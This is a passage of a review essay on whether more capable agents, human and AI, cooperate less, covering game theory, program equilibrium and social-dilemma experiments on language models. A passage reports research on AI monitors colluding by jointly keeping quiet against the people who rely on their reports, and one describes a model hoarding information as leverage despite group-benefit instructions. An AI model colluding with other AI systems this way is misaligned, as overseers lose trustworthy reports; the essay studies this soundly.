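Studies that pool many experiments support a narrower claim. David Rand's own 2016 analysis covered 67 studies, with about 17,600 participants, that encouraged people to rely on intuition, for example by setting deadlines or giving them a distracting task. Encouraging intuition raised cooperation by about 17% when cooperating could not benefit the person who did it, but made no significant difference when it could benefit them later.

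In 2020 Amanda Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments with more than 29,000 participants and found a much smaller overall effect. They could not detect any effect once they excluded six experiments that had told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Asking people to follow their feelings may make them more generous, or they may just be doing what they think the experimenters want. There is little evidence that extra time to think makes people selfish.

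### Why the findings need not conflict

Even if Rand and colleagues had been right about time pressure, their results would have been compatible with the gap between high and low scorers. A self-interested player who thinks carefully can see that she would do better to keep her money in a public goods game played once, but that in a repeated game a partner's future cooperation is worth more than a quick gain, provided the game is likely enough to continue.

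Thinking for longer is also different from being more intelligent. A deadline changes how someone makes one decision, while intelligence affects what she learns over dozens of rounds. Intelligent players may even need less time. In the high-scoring groups that Proto and colleagues studied, players took less time to cooperate than to defect, because cooperation had become routine and breaking it needed thought. They had developed this habit by playing a game that rewarded cooperation, but someone who measured only their speed might have mistaken it for instinct.

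Evidence on whether more intelligent people are more selfish in single-round games is mixed. Stephen Burks and colleagues had trainee truck drivers play a trust game, in which one person sends money and the other decides how much to send back. Proto and colleagues point out that people with higher intelligence scores sent more at the start, which a purely selfish player would not do. When replying, they gave more to partners who had been generous and less to those who had not. But students with higher scores have sometimes defected more in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. The link between intelligence and cooperation is much clearer when partners meet repeatedly.

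### Benefits to the rest of the group

Anomaly and Jones argue that intelligent people make life better for those around them, and that this is a reason for parents to select or edit embryos for intelligence. They contrast Machiavellian intelligence, which helps people exploit each other, with what Jones calls Coasian intelligence, after the economist Ronald Coase. Coase is known for the idea that people who can bargain easily will reach a deal that leaves them jointly as well off as possible, even under bad rules. A person with Coasian intelligence sees that the best way to get something from others is often to offer something in return.

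Much of their case is about benefits outside the laboratory. Intelligent people tend to save more, and banks can lend those savings to their neighbours. They also tend to know more about politics, which may lead to better government. In industries where one mistake can ruin a product, a skilled worker is worth more when everyone else is skilled too. A selfish person could provide any of these benefits, so they are evidence that intelligence can be useful to a group, but not that it makes people more willing to sacrifice anything.

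In some studies, countries with higher average test scores also have less corruption and better economic institutions. This is weak evidence that intelligence makes people more cooperative. Good government may instead be the cause of the higher scores, since it pays for schools and nutrition. National IQ estimates are also unreliable for many countries because they come from small or unrepresentative samples.

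### How far the experiments reach

The differences in intelligence were modest. In the Heidelberg experiment, the lower group had IQ scores between 76 and 106 and the higher group between 102 and 127, so the groups overlapped slightly and few people in either were exceptional. A trend across that range might continue, level off or reverse beyond it. In addition, most participants were students, who are used to following instructions and have similar backgrounds.

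The money at stake was small. Participants in Heidelberg earned about €23 on average over the two sessions, and each point in the game was worth €0.004, so defecting on a cooperative partner immediately gained a player less than one cent. People who cooperate at those stakes may still defect for a year's salary, especially if they would never need the partner again.

The experimenters also supplied institutions that people outside a laboratory have to build and defend. They paid what they had promised, showed each player exactly what the partner had done and allowed only two moves. The games therefore excluded some of the ways in which greater intelligence might weaken a society. An intelligent player could not hide a defection, invent a new kind of cheating or persuade others that the rule did not apply to her. The games also had no outsiders whom two cooperating players could harm, so the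 players' success is weak evidence about whether more intelligent people would be more likely to collude.

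## What game theory says about agents that reason better

Experiments on people can't test reasoning beyond the upper end of human ability, but standard game theory models assume players who reason perfectly. These models show how perfect reasoning would affect cooperation, and the effect depends heavily on the situation. The prisoner's dilemma alone is enough to show this. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

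### A single meeting

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, two self-interested players who reason correctly both defect, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player only has to know her own payoffs to see that defecting is better for her whatever the other player does. She doesn't need to know what he wants, or even whether he is rational. Any harm from better reasoning therefore comes early, because a player who can compare two pairs of numbers is already as likely to defect in this game as a much better reasoner.

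The players don't have to be selfish in the everyday sense. Two charities raising money in the same town might both do better if neither paid for advertising, but each can raise more for its own cause by advertising, whatever the other does.

Taking turns doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart, so that each could help with the other's harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens second correctly predicts that his neighbour won't return the favour, because she'll have no reason to once her own corn is in. He therefore doesn't help her, and both lose part of their harvest.

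### Ten meetings

Suppose the same two players meet exactly ten times, and both know it. In round ten, neither has a reason to keep the other's goodwill because there are no later rounds, so both defect. Both can work this out in advance, so they know in round nine that nothing they do will change round ten, and they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Two perfect reasoners score 10 points each over the ten rounds, while two naive players who always cooperate score 30 each.

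This is probably game theory's best support for Rescher's conclusion. A naive player would also be helpless against a perfect reasoner, who would defect every time and score 50 points to her 0.

Dafoe and colleagues point out that backward induction requires each player to know the length of the game, know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that she knows it, and so on for at least as many levels as there are rounds. They cite evidence that people can follow at least seven levels. With fewer levels than rounds, cooperation need not break down completely. So players who are better at modeling other minds could lose cooperation that less capable players would have kept.

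Each player must also be sure that the other will defect, and a small doubt is enough to change the best move. Suppose a player thinks her partner is probably a constant defector, but might be a retaliator, who cooperates until she defects and then never cooperates again. If she defects from the start, she earns 14 points against a retaliator and 10 against a constant defector. Alternatively, she could cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, giving up on cooperation early if her partner defects. That earns 32 against a retaliator and 9 against a constant defector. If *q* is the probability that he is a retaliator, starting with cooperation is better when

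32*q* + 9(1 − *q*) > 14*q* + 10(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is greater than 1/19, or about 5%.

The economist David Kreps and colleagues proved a related result in 1982. They showed that two rational players can cooperate in equilibrium until close to the end if each suspects that the other may be following tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. This holds even if the suspicion is false. A rational player can encourage the suspicion by cooperating when her partner expects her to defect. Some philosophers conclude that the assumptions behind backward induction undermine themselves, because a player whom everyone believes to be rational could do better by behaving irrationally.

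In practice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people play long games with a known end much as they play games without one, except in the last few rounds. The same entry calls it perhaps unfortunate that these explanations attribute cooperation to gaps in the players' knowledge or ability. More capable agents might close those gaps. If they understood each other well enough to remove all doubt, but still could not make binding promises, they would defect from the first round.

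### No known end

Most relationships have no last round that both sides can identify. Let *w* be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It combines her patience with the chance of another round. If that chance is 0.9 and she values a point next round as much as 0.8 of a point now, *w* is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Suppose both players are permanent retaliators, who never forgive a defection. If they keep cooperating, each expects

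3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

A player who defects now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, so she expects

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, and therefore

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The threat to retaliate is credible because once both players are defecting, neither can gain by cooperating alone. In the early 1950s, John Nash noted in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment that permanent retaliation was an equilibrium.

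Perfect reasoners can therefore keep cooperating when nobody knows which round will be the last. A better reasoner is also less likely to overlook the later losses from defecting. But *w* depends on a player's situation and on what she cares about. Even a brilliant player will defect if she cares only about today, because her *w* is then close to zero.

Even when *w* is high enough to sustain cooperation, constant defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who expects her partner always to defect can do no better than defect too. A player choosing between constant defection and permanent retaliation therefore has to judge how likely her partner is to cooperate, much like a hunter in the stag hunt. If *w* is 0.6, she should cooperate only if she thinks there is more than a 50% chance that he has chosen permanent retaliation too. That threshold falls to 20% if *w* is 0.75, and to about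 6% if *w* is 0.9.

The Warwick experiments on groups sorted by intelligence illustrate that people may not cooperate even when the incentives could sustain cooperation. With the payoffs used there, the threat of permanent retaliation could sustain cooperation if *w*, the chance of another round, was at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 0.08. In one version of the game that chance was 50%, well above the threshold, yet even the high-scoring groups, with one exception, cooperated little.

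Players can also settle into an unequal pattern. Suppose Ruth and Sam both cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds Ruth defects while Sam cooperates. Ruth averages 4 points a round and Sam averages 1.5. If any departure from the pattern leads to permanent defection, and both have a *w* of at least 0.85, neither gains by departing. Sam accepts the pattern because 1.5 is still better than the 1 point a round from permanent defection. Game theorists have proved, in general results known as folk theorems, that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes. A more capable agent might be better at finding an outcome that suits everyone, or at getting the larger share.

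Greater capability may help players start cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues argue that moving to a cooperative equilibrium often takes more understanding than staying in one, because the players have no experience of it working and must either imagine it together or stumble on it. A capable agent could find such an arrangement by reasoning, but its partner would still have to understand it. Dafoe and colleagues think an important strength of tit for tat is that other players can easily see what it is doing.

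### Playing against a copy

A more controversial argument supports cooperation even in a single meeting, if the players think alike. Two copies of an AI model can be far more similar than any two people. Let *p* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as she does, whichever choice she makes. If she cooperates, she gets 3 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, so she expects 3*p*. If she defects, she gets 1 with probability *p* and 5 with probability 1 − *p*, so she expects 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when

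3*p* > 5 − 4*p*,

which means when *p* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. If the other player is certain to choose as she does, she is choosing between 3 and 1.

The argument for cooperating requires that their choices be equally likely to match whether she cooperates or defects. Suppose instead that her partner cooperates with everyone 90% of the time. Their choices will then match 90% of the time if she cooperates but only 10% of the time if she defects, so she expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting. A partner's reliability alone gives her no reason to cooperate in a single meeting, because the argument requires her own choice to be evidence about his.

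This argument holds under evidential decision theory, which recommends the choice that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, but not under causal decision theory, which counts only a choice's effects. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, showed that this is the same dispute as the one over Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box that holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected her to take it alone, and nothing otherwise.

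In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets $1 million if the other leaves the $1,000 behind. Each player's choice therefore serves as a prediction of the other's. Because $1 million is so much more than $1,000, the evidential argument applies even if the prediction is right, on average, only 50.05% of the time.

Lewis himself thought that a rational player would take the $1,000 no matter how alike the two players were. His partner's choice doesn't depend on his own, so taking the money leaves him $1,000 richer than leaving it would. The same objection applies to the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting gains a player 2 points if the copy cooperates and 1 point if the copy defects.

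Leslie (1991) replies that we can get a double to act without causing him to act. If Leslie throws a stone, an exact double in another half of the universe must throw one too, or he wouldn't be an exact double. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it is no worse than real causation as a way to ensure that something happens. The reply is most convincing when the copy is exact. At *p* = 0.75 the evidential argument still favors cooperating, but the partner's cooperation isn't guaranteed, and a causal decision theorist can reasonably say that the player has only learned something about her partner.

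Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the two recommendations presuppose different relationships between the choice and the prediction. If so, the two sides may be reasoning correctly about different games. In any case, able philosophers still defend both answers after decades of increasingly technical work. So we can't assume that very capable AI systems would agree on how to treat their copies. A model's training might lead it to reason either way.

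The dispute matters less when someone decides in advance how the players will behave. A developer who puts the same model on both sides of a game causes both choices, and can train the model to cooperate with its copies. The situation is harder when each player has a different designer. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) examines when such designers would want a policy that cooperates with similar opponents.

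### Programs that read each other

If people design the players in advance, they can also let the players inspect each other. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagines two people who each submit a computer program to play a single prisoner's dilemma. Each program can read the other's text before it chooses. If both people submit the same program, one that cooperates with an identical program and defects against any other, both programs cooperate and each person gets 3. If one person switches to a different program, the other program defects and the person who switched gets at most 1. Neither person can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable even though the game is played only once. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the basic idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard.

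Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could secure if all the others tried to minimize her payoff. The result resembles the folk theorems for repeated games, and it leaves players with the same problem of choosing among many outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

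Requiring identical text makes cooperation fragile, because two programs that behave the same way would defect on each other if one had an extra space in it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász et al., 2014) avoids this with a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that two copies of this program will cooperate, even though each one's decision depends on the other's.

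By Löb's theorem, roughly, if a formal system can prove that a claim would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the claim itself. Take the claim that both programs cooperate. If this claim had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so the claim would be true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate. Andrew Critch and colleagues later showed that this also works for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough. No opponent can exploit such a program, because it never cooperates without a proof that the opponent will cooperate too.

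Another approach replaces proof with simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and the rest copy it. If the probability of cooperating outright is 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average. An opponent that always defects gets 5 points in about one game out of 20 and 1 point in the others, an average of 1.2, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating. Cooper and colleagues consider this kind of program relatively robust because it treats two opponents alike if they act alike.

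These results reverse the outcome for perfect reasoners who meet only once. Cooperation is stable even between players who care only about themselves when each can inspect the other and is bound by its own program. But the designers have to choose the right programs, and each agent has to run the program it shows, since otherwise it could cheat by showing one program and running another.

Real AI systems are also much harder to inspect than these short programs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) therefore study players who have only partial information about each other. One system might be able to question another without seeing how it works inside, or might know only that both come from the same company. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that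 could be stable and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population.

Duclaux and colleagues treat this as a warning about AI systems that check each other's work. If each system is rewarded for reporting the other, but both do better when neither reports, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping quiet, and so colluding against the people who rely on the reports. The experiments used simple programs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. Even so, the results are a reason for developers to think carefully about how much such systems should know about each other.

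### Abilities that help cooperation and harm

Prediction, communication, verification and commitment can all help agents cooperate, but each also has harmful uses, and the risks differ. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) identifies a particularly important problem for the field, which is how to improve cooperative capabilities while reducing exposure to deception and collusion.

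Predicting each other's choices helps players cooperate when their interests are close. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of two researchers choosing which of two problems to work on. One strongly prefers one of the problems, while the other would be happy with either as long as they work together. If the flexible researcher knows what her colleague prefers, she can choose the same problem, but otherwise they may end up working apart. However, a player who can predict her partner can also work out when she could cheat without being noticed.

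Communication easily solves a stag hunt. If a hunter says he will hunt the stag and the other hunter believes him, he does best by hunting it, so she can trust him. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is not credible by itself, because a player who intends to defect would make the same promise. As interests diverge, skill with words becomes more useful for deceiving people.

Honest agents can respond with what economists call costly signals, which are actions that are too hard to fake. Dafoe and colleagues mention a good grade in a very demanding course as a signal of ability. Greater capability could weaken such signals by making them easier to fake.

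Verification is the most direct defence against deception. Modern cryptography allows some kinds of checking without full disclosure. For example, researchers can study many patients' medical data without seeing any individual's records. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends the theory of programs that read each other to players who have private information and can set conditions for revealing it. But verification gives much less protection against coercion or collusion, because it can also help a blackmailer check that his victim has obeyed, or help members of a price-fixing ring check whether anyone has secretly cut prices.

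Commitment is probably the most dangerous of these abilities, because the harmful form is often easier to achieve. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly locks her steering wheel can force the other to give way, though if both do it, they crash. Her commitment is unconditional because she will drive straight whatever the other driver does. Dafoe and colleagues write that unconditional commitments may be the easiest for a single agent to make, because it only has to limit its own options. Solving a prisoner's dilemma requires a conditional commitment to cooperate if and only if the other player does, which is usually much harder to arrange. An agent learning to make commitments may therefore be able to coerce others before it can credibly promise to cooperate with them.

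Conditional commitments can also harm people outside the agreement. For example, many shops promise to match any competitor's lower price. If every shop makes this promise, none can win customers by cutting its price, because the others will immediately match the cut. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites economic models in which such promises make it best for every seller to charge the monopoly price. This solves the sellers' prisoner's dilemma but makes their customers pay more.

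## Whether more capable learned agents cooperate less

AI systems allow a more direct test of Rescher's conclusion than people or mathematical models do. Researchers can put a weaker and a stronger system into the same game, run it a hundred times and count how often each one cooperates. Two papers from 2025 did roughly this and found that language models with extra training in reasoning cooperated much less than models without it, which seemed to support Rescher. Earlier and later experiments have produced more complicated results.

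### Small networks and shared lakes

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of neural networks by trial and error in two simple computer games. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 32 units between input and output. In one game, Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back. Each player can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival for a time. Hitting a rival earns nothing directly, but it leaves the attacker alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, players attacked each other often where apples were scarce and less often where they were plentiful.

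In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one catches it, both get a reward if the other is nearby. The wolves hunted together more when a joint capture brought a larger reward.

Leibo and colleagues worked out the payoffs for cooperative and uncooperative players in Gathering and Wolfpack and found that both games were prisoner's dilemmas. Yet they also found that the same change could encourage cooperation in one game and discourage it in the other. A larger network could have this effect because the harder skill is different in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, so extra capacity helps a player learn to attack. In Wolfpack, staying close to a partner is harder than hunting alone, so extra capacity helps a player learn to cooperate.

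With language models, the first problem was often a lack of foresight. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, the 50 tons left grow back to 100, and the agents can fish like this indefinitely. If they keep taking more, the stock shrinks, and below 5 tons it never recovers. Two other scenarios, about grazing sheep and polluting a river, use the same arithmetic.

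Each model played each scenario five times. Small models such as Llama-3-8B exhausted the resource in the first month every time. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, made it last the full 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so in 7.

The more capable models cooperated more successfully, but they weren't necessarily more willing to make sacrifices, since even a selfish agent benefits from leaving fish to catch next month. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to an inability to work out the long-term effects of a large catch. They also found that models better at forming beliefs about other agents kept the resource going for longer, with a correlation of 0.83.

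### Reasoning models and the price of giving

Rand, Greene and Nowak had argued that reasoning makes people selfish. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) asked whether it does the same to language models. They began with GPT-4o, which has no special training in reasoning. In their public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and contribute all or none of them. The contributions double and the group divides them equally, so a player gets back only 50 of the 100 points they contribute.

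GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in only 33% of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also reduced cooperation by 58%.

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, each made up of a standard model and a reasoning model from the same developer. They ran 100 trials of every game with every model. These are the percentages that cooperated in two of the games:

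| Standard model / reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma: standard | Prisoner's dilemma: reasoning | Public goods: standard | Public goods: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 (OpenAI) | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking (Google) | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| V3 / R1 (DeepSeek) | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

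Every reasoning model cooperated less than its standard counterpart. Each also gave away less in the dictator game, where a player decides how much of 100 points to give to someone who has none. But models from different developers also differed widely. DeepSeek's standard model almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, while Anthropic's reasoning model almost always did.

The other three games measured punishment. In one, the model saw one player take points from another and could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its standard one, but the DeepSeek and Anthropic pairs showed no consistent pattern.

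In a repeated version of the public goods game, groups of four played ten rounds. All-o1 groups cooperated only about 20% of the time and earned less than a fifth as much as all-GPT-4o groups. In groups with two copies of each model, o1 cooperated a little more as the rounds went on, but GPT-4o cooperated much less, and the group's cooperation rate ended below 50%. The o1 agents in mixed groups earned more than their GPT-4o partners, although groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. PhilGoetz had this pattern in mind when he compared intelligence to pollution.

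People often solve this problem with sanctions, so Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let models use them. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round they chose between two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to their group's fund, which grew by 60% before everyone in the group shared it. Members of one group could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. With another 20 tokens set aside for sanctions and left unspent, an agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

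| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | How often it chose the group with sanctions | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
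| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 |

All four standard models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. In an earlier experiment with the same design, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and nearly all of them had joined the group with sanctions by the end. People mostly punished others, whereas the language models mostly rewarded them. The reasoning model o1-mini usually avoided the group with sanctions, and its written explanation was that outside that group it could earn the most by contributing nothing.

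However, o3-mini contributed more when its settings made it reason for longer. We would expect the opposite if reasoning itself made models selfish. The result is weak, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at the highest setting, and contributions in that run fluctuated. The agents in that run also earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had by doing nothing, although contributions averaging 12.6 tokens should have brought them about 47.5 each. Punishment must have removed the difference, since rewards only move tokens between players.

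### When helping costs nothing

In these games, contributing always lowered a player's own score for that round. A model that kept its points may have assumed it was meant to get a high score. Yadav and colleagues ruled this out by letting agents share information without losing anything and telling every agent to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 still completed only a third as many tasks as the less capable o3-mini.

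Yadav and colleagues ran eight models five times each and compared the models' output with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The correlation was 0.16, which is close to zero. With only eight models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The experiment therefore supports the claim that capability doesn't guarantee cooperation, but not that capability reduces it.

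Total output also depends on skill, so the runs where software made all the requests are a better guide to willingness to share. In those runs, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 99% as many tasks as a simple script that always shared, and the other models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek completed at least 70% as many. OpenAI's four models completed only 15% to 30% as many.

The large gap between o3 and o3-mini almost disappears on this measure, and the larger difference is between OpenAI's models and other developers' models. Reasoning training doesn't explain that difference, because Gemini-2.5-Pro is a reasoning model and was the most cooperative of the eight.

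The agents' private notes suggest what went wrong. The agents had nothing to buy or sell, but o3 described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Words about trade and leverage made up 27 of every 1,000 words in its notes and 14 of every 1,000 in GPT-5-mini's, compared with fewer than 2 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. An agent that cared only about its own revenue might have hoped to get something in return for sharing, but these agents had instructions to care about the group's revenue. The notes may be rationalisations rather than the real reasons for a model's choices, although they fit its behaviour.

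### Longer memories

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a better memory often made agents cooperate less in repeated games, even though an agent needs some memory to reward or punish a partner's earlier moves. The study tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players claim compensation for identical lost luggage, and each gains by claiming slightly less than the other.

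Liu and colleagues had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds. They told the agents that another round was 99% likely and instructed them to maximise their total long-run reward. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, and ran each combination three times.

Agents usually defected when they could see no past rounds, but most cooperated much more when they could see one or two. As they saw more rounds, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or more in the other 10. GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two past rounds and 21% when it could see 80.

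Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and that both then stay in the visible history for dozens of rounds and provoke more defections. To test whether the history's contents mattered rather than its length, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way.

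As the record grew, words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer in the models' written reasoning, while words about risk and betrayal stayed about as common. Models also seemed to cooperate less when they wrote out their reasoning. In one game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it gave only its decision, but in 7% of rounds when it had to reason first. This is an extreme case, since Liu and colleagues chose it from the game where reasoning reduced that model's cooperation the most.

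Capability means how well an agent achieves its goal, so a longer memory does not necessarily make an agent more capable. These agents' goal was a high total reward, and a longer record made many of them earn less as well as cooperate less. In the trust game, the reward of Google's Gemma-3-12B fell from 8.6 to 5.2.

GPT-OSS-120B has about six times as many parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training, as GPT-OSS-20B. In the same data, the larger model cooperated more in all four games when the agents could see two past rounds. In the trust game, its cooperation rate was 93%, compared with 29% for the smaller model. When the agents could see 80 past rounds, the larger model still cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, but both models had almost stopped contributing in the public goods game.

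### Models released since

GPT-4o and o1, the best-known pair in this research, date from 2024 and by October 2026 were several generations behind the most capable models. Newer models do not show the same contrast between standard and reasoning versions.

*CoopEval* (2026) covers four social dilemmas. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, the recent models, both standard and reasoning, consistently defected, usually in every trial. GPT-4o was more cooperative, but when successful agents spread through a population at the expense of others, cooperative agents like GPT-4o died out and everyone's payoffs fell.

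*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports a similar result for nine models, including GPT 5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a single prisoner's dilemma, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Part of the gap that Li and Shirado found between o1 and GPT-4o may therefore exist because GPT-4o was unusually cooperative.

If newer models are more capable and also defect more, that gives the pessimistic view only limited support, because these models changed their behaviour when they had a reason to. When the same experiments gave them a score for how similar their partner was to them, some switched from defecting to full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%, though the effect varied greatly from model to model. This switch fits the evidential argument for cooperating with a copy, and models came closer to the formal theory when they reasoned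 for longer. So reasoning can lead a model to cooperate as well as to defect, depending on what it knows about its partner.

The harmony game, in which each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does, provides related evidence. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that reasoning models cooperated almost uniformly in this game, while earlier standard models did so less reliably. The reasoning models seem to have been better at distinguishing real dilemmas from games that only resemble them. If so, some of the standard models' cooperation in other games may have been habit rather than a result of understanding those games.

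*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5% and 6.3%. In competitive games such as auctions, models from different developers all played close to the theoretical best. Their similar strategic skill suggests that the gap in cooperation comes from disposition.

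However, a developer's average doesn't predict every result. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, defected almost every time in the single prisoner's dilemma.

Many of the newer models in these experiments are small, cheap ones rather than their developers' best. Perrault and Wilder tested two models closer to the frontier: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was generous only to some partners, and Claude Fable 5.1, which was generous to almost all. Fable's generosity suggests that greater capability does not always make models selfish.

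### What the comparisons can show

Most of the evidence that capability harms cooperation is about reasoning training. But a model can also become more capable by growing larger, knowing more or understanding other agents better. Results from the fishing scenarios and the two GPT-OSS models suggest that larger models often cooperate more, at least in repeated games where cooperation is beneficial. So whether more capable agents cooperate less depends partly on which kind of capability researchers vary.

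Two models also rarely differ in reasoning alone. Li and Shirado assumed that paired models had similar foundations because they were released around the same time, but a developer may change many things between releases. Two of their comparisons avoid this problem by testing the same model with and without reasoning. GPT-4o's cooperation fell from 96% to 33% when it had to write out its reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 100% to 96% in the prisoner's dilemma when it used extended thinking. Reasoning therefore reduced cooperation in both models, but by very different amounts. A plausible explanation is that reasoning helps a model act on its interpretation of its goal.

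Prompts can influence that aim. Li and Shirado described each game without stating a goal. When GPT-4o broke its decision into steps, it came up with "ensure self-interest" as one of them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also stated no goal, but they asked agents to think about "the best strategy" and showed each one its rank among the players, so a model could easily conclude that it was supposed to win.

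A model may also recognise the game. Textbooks and websites often explain the prisoner's dilemma, and usually say that a rational player defects, so a model that defects may just be giving the answer it learned. The researchers took some precautions. Li and Shirado did not tell models that their game was repeated, in case the models had read that cooperation is the best approach to repeated games. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their game as a story for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, and the two models behaved much as before, although a story about contributing to a common fund is still fairly recognisable.

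Finally, if the aim in a single prisoner's dilemma is to score points, a model that defects and keeps its 100 points has chosen correctly. Its choice also harms nobody, because the points are worthless and the partner is imaginary. We therefore can't infer from it that the model would let down a real colleague.

The same excuse works less well for the repeated game. If all four players contribute, each receives 200 points a round. A player who stops contributing receives 250 once and then, if the others stop too, 100 in every later round. The threat of losing the others' contributions can sustain cooperation if the weight *w* on the next round is at least

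(250 − 200)/(250 − 100) = 1/3.

After a few rounds with the same partners, an agent had good reason to expect more rounds with them. Yet groups of o1 agents continued to cooperate only about 20% of the time, and every member earned less than it could have. Ten rounds may be too few for a fair test, though, because in the Warwick experiments the more intelligent people began to cooperate more than the others only after about twenty.

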